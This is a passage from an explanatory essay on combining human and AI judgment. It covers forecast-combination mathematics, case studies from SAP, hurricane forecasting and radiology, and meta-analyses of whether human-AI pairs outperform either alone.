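Adjustment can still be worthwhile. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009). In three of the four, planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often did harm. This may be because a planner who makes a large change usually knows about something specific, such as a promotion, whereas many small changes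 are just tinkering. Planners who raised a forecast were much less likely to improve it than planners who lowered one, which suggests optimism about sales. The study compares adjusted forecasts with unadjusted ones, so it can't show whether the same planners would have contributed more by forecasting separately.

### The mathematics of combining

John Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to weight two forecasts in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). Their formula needs two facts about each forecaster's record and one about the pair. Both forecasts must be unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over time. Each has an error spread, *s*₁ for the planner and *s*₂ for the model, which is the standard deviation of its errors and roughly the size of a typical miss. The correlation *r* measures how far the two go wrong together. It is 1 if their errors always move in step and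 0 if they are unrelated. If the planner's forecast gets weight *w* and the model's gets the rest, the errors of the combined forecast have this variance:

*w*²*s*₁² + (1 − *w*)²*s*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r* *s*₁*s*₂

The combined error spread is the square root of the variance. Combining forecasts helps because the weights are squared, so a forecast with half the weight contributes only a quarter of its variance. The last term reduces this benefit when the two forecasters tend to make the same errors.

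Suppose the planner's spread is 10 and the model's is 8, in hundreds of bicycles. With equal weights, the combined variance is 25 + 16 + 40*r*. If *r* is 0.2, the variance is 49 and the combined spread is 7.0, which is better than the model's 8. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a machine together do better than either alone. If *r* is 0.9, the variance is 77 and the spread is about 8.8, so the company would do better to use the model's forecast alone.

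Equal weights are rarely the best ones. The weight on the planner that gives the smallest variance is

(*s*₂² − *r* *s*₁*s*₂) ÷ (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂)

| Correlation of errors | Spread with equal weights | Best weight on the planner | Spread with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.0 | 36% | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 29% | 7.6 |
| 0.7 | 8.3 | 15% | 7.9 |
| 0.8 | 8.5 | 0% | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | −40% | 7.8 |

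The planner's forecast should get a positive weight only if *r* is below *s*₂/*s*₁, which here is 8/10. This is because adding it to the model's forecast with a very small weight *w* changes the variance by about 2*w*(*r* *s*₁*s*₂ − *s*₂²), which is a reduction only when *r* *s*₁ is smaller than *s*₂. So a planner who is less accurate than the model can still improve the forecast if enough of the planner's errors are not shared by the model. A simple average of the two beats the model only if *r* is below 0.575. Between 0.575 and 0.8, the planner's forecast helps only if its weight is less than half.

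The planner's weight in the last row is negative because, when *r* is 0.9, the planner tends to make the model's mistakes in an exaggerated form. A planner's forecast above the model's is then a sign that the model's is already too high, so the formula moves the final number away from the planner's. Few managers would want to explain that to the planner, and they would need a very reliable estimate of *r* to justify it.

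With the best weights, the combined spread is never larger than the smaller of the two original spreads. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* call this theorem "Diversification Pays". But the theorem assumes that the company knows the spreads and the correlation, when it has to estimate them from past errors. After five years of quarterly forecasts, it has only 20 pairs. If their errors show a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.77, and the best weight on the planner anywhere from a few per cent to nearly 40. A simple average may then do better than falsely precise weights. Another option, which Bates and Granger also considered, is to ignore the correlation and weight each forecast by its accuracy alone, which would give the planner 39 per cent.

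A correlation of 0.2 is also optimistic for two forecasters who study the same sales records. In *Combining Forecasts*, a review of the research, Armstrong writes that forecasts are "almost always positively correlated and often highly so". The best way to lower the correlation is to give the planner different information. The planner will probably contribute more by spending an afternoon phoning retailers than by looking again at the sales data the model has already fitted.

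The company should correct the planner's bias by subtracting the planner's usual error before averaging the two forecasts. If the planner's forecast is 1,000 bicycles too high every quarter, an equal average will be about 500 too high because of it, however low the correlation between the planner's errors and the machine's.

### SAP and the forecasts its staff no longer change

SAP, the German business software company, has described its own forecasting several times. It sells the software involved, so it has an interest in the results.

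In SAP's *Introduction to the Use case* (2022), a controller, a finance specialist who plans and monitors costs, explains how to forecast infrastructure expenses. The controller made these forecasts seven times a year. One click now produced six machine forecasts in under five minutes. They differed in how much history they used and how finely they divided the costs. The controller chose one and stored the other five to see later which had come closest.

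This arrangement includes two parts of the parallel procedure, the comparison and the scoring, but machines make all six forecasts and the controller only picks one. The company can use the stored forecasts to check whether the controller's picks beat a plain average of the six. If they don't, it could use the average and save the few minutes the choice takes.

SAP compared people with the machine more directly when it forecast its headcount. In an interview with Schäffer (2024), *Nur wenn wir unser Mindset ändern, kann die Transformation gelingen*, SAP's chief controlling officer, Sebastian Behrendt, says a team leader showed him after one forecast that staff had made the result worse by changing the system's figures by hand. SAP has since instructed its controllers to change nothing in the headcount forecast for the next quarter, and Behrendt credits the technology with saving more than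 30 per cent of the time spent on headcount planning. Accuracy matters here because personnel cost SAP almost €15 billion, nearly 60 per cent of its total costs, so an error of 1 per cent comes to about €150 million.

Behrendt gives no error figures and doesn't say how many forecasts the comparison covered. The staff also started from the machine's number, so the comparison tested their adjustments to it. A controller who had forecast headcount separately might have contributed something, but probably not much, because most of the people SAP will employ next quarter already work there and the system has their records.

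People still influence the forecast through its assumptions. When Covid arrived in early 2020, employees became less willing to change jobs, so the old departure rates no longer applied. According to Behrendt, SAP would once have had to contact 500 controllers around the world to agree on new assumptions, then trust each of them to enter the numbers. Now a central team enters values estimated with AI once for everyone. This is faster and more consistent, but as the formula shows, a mistake in a central assumption affects every country, whereas the separate mistakes of 500 controllers partly cancel out.

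Behrendt says that SAP uses the AI's plan for new orders as an additional figure for steering the business. That sounds closer to a parallel forecast, but Behrendt doesn't explain who compares it with what.

By 2026, algorithms were generating most of the forecasts in at least one part of SAP. "About 90% of my forecasts are generated by algorithms," Renaud Heyd says in The CFO's *Navigating the 2026 forecast with SAP's Renaud Heyd*. The magazine misleadingly calls Heyd the "CFO of SAP". Dominik Asam has been chief financial officer of the whole group since March 2023, according to SAP's page *Dominik Asam*. The Org, a directory of company organisation charts, lists Heyd as one of several people at SAP with the title of chief financial officer and doesn't name the unit. "My forecasts" may therefore mean those of a single division. The 90 per cent figure also doesn't measure how often people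 change the numbers afterwards, or how much money the other 10 per cent covers.

### Hurricane forecasters and DeepMind

Weather forecasters keep much better records of their accuracy. The US National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast for every active storm every six hours, and after each season it compares each forecast with the storm's actual position and wind speed. Since 2025 its forecasters have also had AI models, including one from Google DeepMind. These models learn patterns from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations that govern the atmosphere, as older models do. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says that the company's model can give an extra day of warning.

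Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) report in the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* that the official forecasts of Atlantic storm positions beat nearly every model in 2025. The exception was DeepMind's model, which was slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model did particularly well from two to five days ahead. Wallace Hogsett, then the center's science officer, says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast surpasses "any individual model forecast", but the center's own figures for storm tracks don't quite support that.

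The gap widened in 2026. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30 per cent at five days, while the two were about level on wind speed. The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who once advised the center, reported them in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). In his mid-October update, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026), DeepMind was still ahead on track in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

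These results are preliminary. The center published its verification of the 2025 season at the end of March 2026, so the official figures for 2026 will probably not appear until spring 2027. The Atlantic sample is also small, although the Pacific was much busier. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms in the Atlantic, only one of them a hurricane, Isaias.

Forecasters look at the models before they make the official forecast, so this comparison does not test independent human forecasts against the models. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), written the day before landfall, explains that the physics-based models put the storm further west and the AI models put it further east. The official track leaned towards DeepMind's model and a blend called HCCA because they had predicted storm tracks best that year. In the formula's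 terms, the official forecast already contains a good deal of DeepMind's.

The overlap is imperfect because the center releases its forecast three hours after the nominal start of each cycle, and a large model often finishes its run too late for that. Forecasters then use the model's previous run, six or twelve hours old, after software has shifted it to match the storm's current position. The center makes the same adjustment before it compares late models with the official forecast, so they don't get an unfair advantage.

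A forecast that draws on the best model can still do worse than that model. One reason is that when one model is much better than the rest, giving even a little weight to the others can reduce accuracy. The physics-based models missed Isaias badly. Lowry reports that two of the main ones put the storm too far west and at least 24 hours late, while DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, three days ahead.

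The center also gives up some accuracy on purpose. A computer model may move a storm 100 miles west in one run and back again in the next. Forecasters prefer to change the track gradually, since a county can't order an evacuation in the morning and cancel it in the afternoon. Average error doesn't measure this consistency, which the center's users need. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's forecasts had much lower track errors than the official forecast but, according to Lowry, jumped erratically at first.

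HCCA is a mechanical version of what Bates and Granger proposed. It weights several models by their past performance and corrects their biases, so the difference between HCCA and the official forecast is a rough measure of what the forecasters add. In 2025 the official Atlantic tracks beat HCCA. But the center added DeepMind's model to some of its blends only in 2026, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP story. Part of the forecasters' advantage in 2025 may therefore have come from seeing a very good model that HCCA left out.

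The case for human forecasters is stronger for rapid intensification, when a storm strengthens very quickly. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official forecasts predicted these episodes better than the models did in 2025. Dan Brown, who runs the center's operations, told AFP that an algorithm doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. Because forecasters use this information, some of their errors should be independent of the models'. The center's director told Meszaros (2026), in an interview for *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that the center's blended intensity forecast was also better than DeepMind's during Isaias.

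Combining AI and physics-based models also helps because, as Hogsett explains, they make different types of errors. They are not completely independent, since Brown notes that the AI models trained on a baseline built by physics-based models. In Lowry's September figures, HCCA, a weighted combination of models, had the best wind speed forecasts of 2026, ahead of both DeepMind, the best single model, and the official forecast made by people.

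### Stock analysts and language models

Researchers can come closer to true parallel forecasts by studying stock analysts. They build a machine, give it only the information that was public when the analysts made their forecasts, and compare its forecasts with theirs. The analysts published years before the machine was built, so they can't have copied it.

*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024), by Sean Cao, Wei Jiang and colleagues, compared analysts' forecasts with those of a machine that used company disclosures, industry trends and macroeconomic data. The machine predicted stock returns better than most analysts. It did better where information was plentiful and open, while analysts did better where important knowledge was hard to find in the data, for instance when companies were in financial distress or their value lay in intangible assets such as patents and brands. Combining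 the two sets of forecasts improved on the machine alone and substantially reduced extreme errors.

This fits the formula well. An analyst who has watched a company's managers get through two earlier crises knows something that isn't in the accounts, so the analyst's errors differ from the machine's. The result on extreme errors may matter most to an investor, who can survive many small mistakes but perhaps not a single huge one.

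But a machine built afterwards has an advantage because its designers know which methods have worked since, even if they keep later data out of the training. And if investors had had access to such a machine at the time, they would have traded on its forecasts and changed the prices it was predicting.

The balance also depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. Tim de Silva and David Thesmar, in *Noise in Expectations* (2024), compared analysts' earnings forecasts with statistical ones. The analysts were more accurate in the short run but less accurate in the long run. Their information advantage shrank quickly as they forecast further ahead, while their bias and noise (random scatter in their judgments) grew. A company could therefore weight human and statistical forecasts differently at different horizons. The bicycle planner may know which shops open next month but have no special insight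 into sales in three years.

Language models let researchers compare combining forecasts with adjusting them, because a model's forecast can either be averaged with people's or revised after the model sees theirs. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked 12 language models for the probabilities of 31 future events. The median of the models' answers was about as accurate as that of 925 people in a forecasting tournament. The researchers then showed two of the models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, the people's median forecast and let them revise their own. The two models' accuracy improved by between 17 and 28 per cent, but averaging each model's original forecast with the people's was more accurate than the revised forecasts.

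In this study the machine, rather than the people, adjusted its forecast, and the result was less accurate than combining the two forecasts arithmetically. The study is small, and language models have improved so much since then that its comparison of people with models is out of date. Newer models might also revise their forecasts more sensibly. The result is still a reason to collect both forecasts before either side sees the other's, since the company can share them afterwards.

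In another 2024 experiment by some of the same researchers, people who could consult a language model made forecasts roughly a quarter more accurate than those of people with a weaker assistant. Help from a machine can improve an individual's forecast, but its effect on a combined forecast depends on how much of their own thinking people still contribute.

### What a large gap tells a manager

In the earlier example, the planner forecast 12,000 bicycles and the model forecast 10,000. Because the forecasts are 2,000 apart, the manager knows before the quarter begins that at least one of them will be wrong by 1,000 or more. The manager could not have learned this from a single forecast.

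Whether the gap between the two forecasts is unusually large depends on the pair's history, and the gap alone doesn't show which forecast is wrong. With the spreads in the earlier example and a correlation of 0.2, the gap has a spread of about 1,150 bicycles, so a difference of 2,000 should occur about once in 12 quarters. With a correlation of 0.9, the spread of the gap is only about 450, and a difference of 2,000 would be so unusual that something has probably changed or broken.

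The manager can start with simple explanations for the difference. The model may have missed a week of sales or counted a cancelled order. The planner may have included children's bicycles when the model did not. Comparing parallel forecasts is an easy way to catch such faults, because a fault rarely affects both numbers in the same way.

If the data are sound, the manager can turn to the planner's written reasons. The retailer's six new shops are a good reason to move towards 12,000, because the manager can check the plans with a phone call and estimate how many bicycles the shops might sell. "The market feels strong" is a weaker reason, because the recent sales behind that feeling are already in the model. The model's forecast needs the same scrutiny. It may show a fall because last year's figures include a strike that will not happen again.

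When nobody can explain the gap, the past record is the best guide. With a correlation of 0.2, the best weights put 36 per cent on the planner, so the company should move 36 per cent of the way from the model's number to the planner's, to about 10,700. If running short of bicycles costs much more than having some left over, the company may sensibly order more than it expects to sell. It should still record the forecast separately from the order so that it can score the forecast later.

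A small gap between the two forecasts is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because forecasters who rely on the same records will agree even when those records are about to mislead them both. In early 2020, a planner and a model could both have based their forecasts on the previous spring's sales and agreed almost perfectly, just before the pandemic made those forecasts useless.

Managers may also learn more from separately scoring the cases where the two forecasts differ widely than from the overall averages, because the choice between forecasts hardly matters when they are nearly equal. But wide differences are rare, and a planner who came closer than the model in 12 of 20 such cases could easily have been lucky.

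### How copying spoils the procedure

Parallel forecasting depends on planners making their forecasts without seeing the model's. That is hard to keep up once the model has a good reputation, because starting from its number is less work, and a planner who disagrees with it and turns out wrong has to explain the error alone.

The damage can be invisible in the planner's scores. In the example with spreads of 1,000 and 800 bicycles and a correlation of 0.2, suppose the planner starts looking at the model's forecasts and moves each of their own 80 per cent of the way towards the model's. The planner's error spread falls from 1,000 to about 710, so the planner appears more accurate than the model. But the correlation between their errors rises to about 0.96, and the spread of the equal average increases from 700 to about 750. A manager who rewards the planner for accuracy would be rewarding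 a change that makes the final forecast worse.

A smaller move toward the model's forecast does no such harm. If the planner goes only halfway, the average improves very slightly, because equal weights gave the planner too much influence. As the copying approaches 100 per cent, the average turns into the model's forecast and the planner's forecast adds nothing. The planner may also stop ringing retailers, and then the company loses the information from those calls, whatever weights it uses.

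If the gap between the planner's forecasts and the model's shrinks over the years, the planner may be copying the model. There are also innocent explanations, such as both having better data than before. To check, the company could withhold the model's forecasts for a random selection of products until the planner has finished. If the planner's numbers are much further from the model's on those products than on the rest, the planner has been copying.

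The model can also copy the planner's mistakes. It learns from past sales, which can't exceed the number of bicycles in the shops. If the planner ordered too few for years, the records will show low sales even where customers left without a bicycle, and the model will learn to forecast too low. Recording the orders that the company could not fill would help to correct this.

SAP deliberately ended the comparison for next quarter's headcount. This is a sensible way to save the controllers' time if the machine is better and they have nothing to add. But nobody would notice if the machine's advantage disappeared after a reorganisation or a change in hiring. To keep the comparison up to date, the company could ask a few controllers to make a separate forecast for a handful of departments each year, which would take little time.

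Hurricane forecasters can't reasonably ignore their best model while a storm approaches a city, but they could forecast old storms from the aircraft and satellite data before looking at the models' tracks. If they didn't remember where the storms went, this would measure their independent skill more directly than any season's official scores.

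## Does a person working with AI decide better than either alone?

On average, people decide better with AI than without it, but the pair does worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Experiments with both older and newer AI show this. Results vary widely, and in some experiments the pair did better than either alone. But when the machine is already very accurate, a person who checks every answer can add more errors than they remove. Giving some cases to the machine and others to the person may then work better than having both judge each case.

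### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

Suppose the bicycle planner's forecasts miss by 1,000 bicycles on average, the model's by 600, and the planner's with the model's help by 750. The company that sells the model can truthfully say that it cuts the planner's average error by 25 per cent, but the finance director can correctly reply that the bicycle maker would do better to use the model alone. They disagree because the seller compares the pair with the unaided planner rather than with the more accurate of the planner and the model.

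Only the finance director's comparison tests for complementarity. Researchers often call a gain over the unaided person "human augmentation", regardless of who holds the decision right. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity for a particular task, set of cases and way of working together. A doctor and a program might therefore achieve it on one hospital's scans but not another's.

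The relevant comparison depends on the choices available. If a hospital must have a doctor decide every case, it only needs to know whether the doctor does better with the software. If the bicycle maker can use the model alone, it also needs to know whether the planner working with the model does better than the model alone.

### What the meta-analyses found

The best-known evidence is now partly out of date. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used non-generative AI. Each effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, which lets researchers pool measures as different as accuracy and speed.

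People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

Pairs outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was stronger alone, by an effect size of 0.46, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. They did worse than their better member by 0.27 when choosing from a fixed set of options, and better by 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference.

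In one set of experiments, the task changed while the screen, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy of 73 per cent stayed the same. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 69 per cent with the AI, which was less than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent on their own and 90 per cent with the AI, which was more than either alone. If the errors of person and AI were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right about 88 per cent of the time on the hotel reviews and 95 per cent on the birds. The pairs came close to that figure on the birds but fell well short of it on the hotel reviews.

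Thomas Malone told MIT Sloan, his business school, that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. A simpler possible explanation is that people made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so when the AI was better at the task, the weaker party usually had the final say. Too few experiments gave the AI the final say to separate the two explanations.

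The shortfall does not yet appear to be closing, although studies from 2022 and 2023 suggested it might be. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among those studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger analysis of generative AI, used AI agents to search for experiments, read them and extract the results. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI beat unaided people by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two, person or AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

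That doesn't show that the shortfall has grown, since the two confidence intervals overlap. Without eight experiments with outlying results, the estimated shortfall drops to 0.20. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a test of the AI alone. Researchers may be more likely to run that test when they expect the AI to do well, which would make pairs look worse than they usually are. The baseline is also slightly unfair to the pair, because researchers identify the better of the person and the AI after seeing the scores, while a manager has to choose in advance.

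Mistakes by the AI agents could also have affected the figures. A model from a different developer rechecked 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90 per cent of those based on abstracts and 83 per cent of those based on full papers, and it found no errors in the averages, spreads or sample sizes. These results are reassuring, but the samples were small.

### Pairs that beat both of their members

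Some pairs succeed even though the average is negative, and one of them did a job much like the bicycle planner's. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared three ways of deciding how much stock to order, all starting from a conventional algorithm's recommendation. A person decided, a language model decided, or a person decided after the language model had worked on the recommendation. The third scored 0.534 on average, about 10 per cent more than the 0.484 of the better alternative. The experiment had enough participants that chance differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. But it used only three sequences of demand, so the result might not hold for a product that sells differently.

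*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working alone answered 55.5 per cent of a set of questions correctly, and that people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o also helped people with questions it couldn't solve alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers. A clarification or a partly right argument can help someone who would otherwise get stuck. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model leaves fewer failures for a person to make up for.

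*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) offers another response to the discouraging average in the 2024 analysis, arguing that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. This is plausible, since someone who never finds out whether the AI was right cannot learn when to trust it. The bicycle planner finds out only four times a year. Experiments with better feedback would therefore show what pairs can achieve in workplaces that also provide it.

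### What the medical trials compare

To show complementarity, a trial needs results for people alone, the machine alone and both together. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports all three from a radiology experiment. In it, 227 professional radiologists examined chest X-rays from past patients. They had either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. No definitive test exists for most of the conditions, so the researchers took the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

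The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve it, bringing their estimates 4 per cent closer to the panel's answers. The radiologists did take the AI into account, as its predictions moved their estimates 18 per cent closer to the AI's. They did better with its help when it was confident that a condition was absent and worse when it was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

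Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of only about 0.26, where 1 would have been ideal, and their own judgment a weight of 0.88. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist might suspect disease because of a faint shadow, see that the AI gives a probability of 40 per cent because of the same shadow, and so count the shadow twice. In the combination formula for parallel forecasts, this amounts to assuming that the correlation is zero. Someone who weighted both sources correctly would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists, so combining them could have improved accuracy.

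The experiment did not test how radiologists would do with newer software (the AI came from a 2019 project) or after years of working with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) gives some idea of how habits change in a real hospital system. It followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as their hospitals introduced AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12 per cent. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or just become less inclined to question its results. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled and patient mortality did not change, which is better evidence about workload than about accuracy. The study also can't show whether the AI alone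 would have done as well.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it.

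This is strong evidence that radiologists with AI do better than radiologists without it. But no group had its mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. It also can't separate the benefit of the AI's help with detection from the benefit of directing radiologists' time to particular mammograms.

The percentages are the cancers found at screening as a share of all cancers found either at screening or later, between screenings. They would rise if AI found more slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the improvement was in invasive cancers and not in the earliest kind, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Cancers between screenings fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, but the trial's results were compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18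 per cent rise.

Microsoft's October 2026 study in *Science* compares AI alone with doctors alone. In its system, MAI-DxO, a simulated panel of medical experts chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the work, a separate language model holds the case file and releases information as the doctor or the AI asks for it.

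EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, got 83 per cent of complex cases right. Doctors got 36 per cent right with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and doctors 47 per cent. The doctors were general physicians working alone. In practice, they would probably refer many of the harder cases to specialists.

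The study didn't include a group of doctors using MAI-DxO, so the results don't directly show how well they would do with it. It also didn't measure patient outcomes, because the cases were simulated. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with doctors' independent ones. If the researchers record both for every patient, they can also find out how often a doctor is right when the system is wrong, which limits how much a doctor could improve on the system's accuracy.

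### How review can add errors

A simple model shows why adding a good reviewer to a very good machine can make the results worse. Suppose that every case has a right answer and a wrong one. The machine errs at rate *e*. A person reviews every answer, catches a share *d* of the errors, and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct answers. The final error rate is the errors that the reviewer misses plus the ones that the reviewer creates:

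*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the machine is wrong in 2 per cent of 10,000 cases, and the reviewer catches half of its errors but overturns 3 per cent of its correct answers. The reviewer catches 100 of the machine's 200 errors but overturns 294 of its 9,800 correct answers. That leaves 394 errors, so review has raised the error rate from 2 per cent to about 3.9 per cent.

This reviewer adds more errors than they remove, although most people would call them competent because 97 per cent of the correct answers survive the review. Review reduces errors only if *d*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *d* and *f* are the reviewer's chances of rejecting a wrong answer and a correct one, and *e* is the share of answers that are wrong before review. Here there are 49 correct answers for every wrong one, so the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as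 a correct one, but is only about 17 times as likely.

The table shows what happens to the same reviewer as the machine improves.

| Machine's error rate | Error rate after review | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to reject a wrong answer than a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.4% | 4 |
| 10% | 7.7% | 9 |
| 5% | 5.4% | 19 |
| 2% | 3.9% | 49 |
| 0.5% | 3.2% | 199 |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 999 |

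Human review reduces errors when the machine's error rate is above about 5.7 per cent and adds errors when it is lower. The reviewer overturns 3 per cent of the machine's correct answers, so as the machine's error rate approaches zero, the final error rate approaches 3 per cent, and nearly all the remaining mistakes are the reviewer's.

In practice, a reviewer's *d* and *f* can change. Someone who rarely sees the machine make a mistake may overrule it less often, which reduces both. A better machine's errors may also be harder to spot. When the radiologists went from rejecting 30 per cent of the clots the AI reported to rejecting 12 per cent, at least one of the two rates had changed, but without the true diagnoses nobody can tell which changed more.

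A perfectly rational reviewer would never make decisions worse on average, because they would overrule the machine only when their evidence was strong enough to outweigh its record. If the machine is right 98 per cent of the time, they would not act on most of their doubts. The model is therefore an argument against overruling the machine too readily, and a company can ask reviewers to do so only for a specific reason they can write down. This won't help if they can't tell good reasons from bad ones, and it may make them accept more of the machine's wrong advice, which people already tend to follow.

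Review is even harder when there are more than two possible answers. A doctor who suspects that MAI-DxO has the wrong diagnosis also has to find the right one, and general physicians found it unaided in only 36 per cent of the difficult cases. The formula counts every error caught as an error corrected, so it overstates how much the reviewer helps in such cases.

### Reasons to keep a person anyway

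One good reason is that the person may know something the machine does not. The bicycle planner knows about the retailer's six new shops, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists' judgments contained useful information that the AI's predictions did not. But people may stop using what they know once they see a machine's answer. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI and clinical history. Without AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable. When the AI's prediction appeared beside the history, the history helped less in those cases than in others.

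The company could instead have the planner enter the expected sales of the six shops into the model. The model can then include them in its forecast, and the planner doesn't have to decide how far to move the whole forecast. This works for facts that somebody can anticipate and record, but less well for a doctor's impression that a patient looks much sicker than the test results suggest.

A person may also catch the rare disastrous error, which barely affects the average error rate. Suppose one of the machine's 200 errors would cost €1 million and every other error, including the reviewer's, would cost €1,000. If the 100 errors the reviewer catches include the disastrous one, catching them saves €1,099,000, while the 294 good answers the reviewer overturns cost €294,000. Review is then well worth having, even though it nearly doubles the number of errors.

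This depends on the reviewer noticing the disaster. A planner would probably stop an order for ten million bicycles, but a fixed limit on order size would stop it too, without overturning 294 good orders. Human review is more useful against disasters that nobody thought to write a rule for, and least useful against those that look ordinary on the reviewer's screen, such as a plausible dose for the wrong patient.

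Other reasons for involving a person have nothing to do with accuracy. A patient may be owed a conversation with somebody who can explain a diagnosis and answer for it, and a person refused a bank loan may be owed a hearing. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted in their 2024 analysis that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. Evidence about error rates can't refute such reasons, but it can show how many extra errors result from acting on them. In the example, having a person review every case adds 194 errors in 10,000, which harm the people whose cases are decided wrongly. A bank that wants to give applicants a hearing could have its staff explain decisions and reopen only those that applicants contest.

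Keeping people in practice is another reason. AutoAnalysis doesn't establish how important it is, because its estimates don't show how working with AI affects learning or how well people retain skills over time.

### Dividing the cases

An organisation can use both human and machine judgment by sending each case to either a person or an AI, whichever is better at that kind of case, and letting them decide alone.

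Suppose a hospital's AI flags the scans it is more likely to misread. On the 80 per cent of scans it does not flag, it errs 1 per cent of the time and the doctors err 4 per cent of the time. On the 20 per cent it flags, it errs 20 per cent of the time and the doctors 12 per cent.

| Who decides | Errors per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 8 + 40 = 48 |
| Doctors alone | 32 + 24 = 56 |
| AI when confident, doctors otherwise | 8 + 24 = 32 |

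The divided system makes a third fewer errors than the AI alone, and the doctors read only a fifth of the scans. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity* defines complementarity as requiring person and machine to exchange information, so this system would not qualify. It easily passes the simpler test of whether the two together do better than either alone.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated what such a division could achieve with their radiologists, using the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with AI. They assumed that a radiologist's reading cost $10 and the AI's cost nothing. For one common abnormality, the most accurate division produced better decisions than radiologists alone and saved $4.90 per case. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the best division assigned almost every case to the AI. Even when a missed diagnosis cost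 far more, that division involved radiologists in only about half the cases, and in most of those they did better without seeing the AI's prediction.

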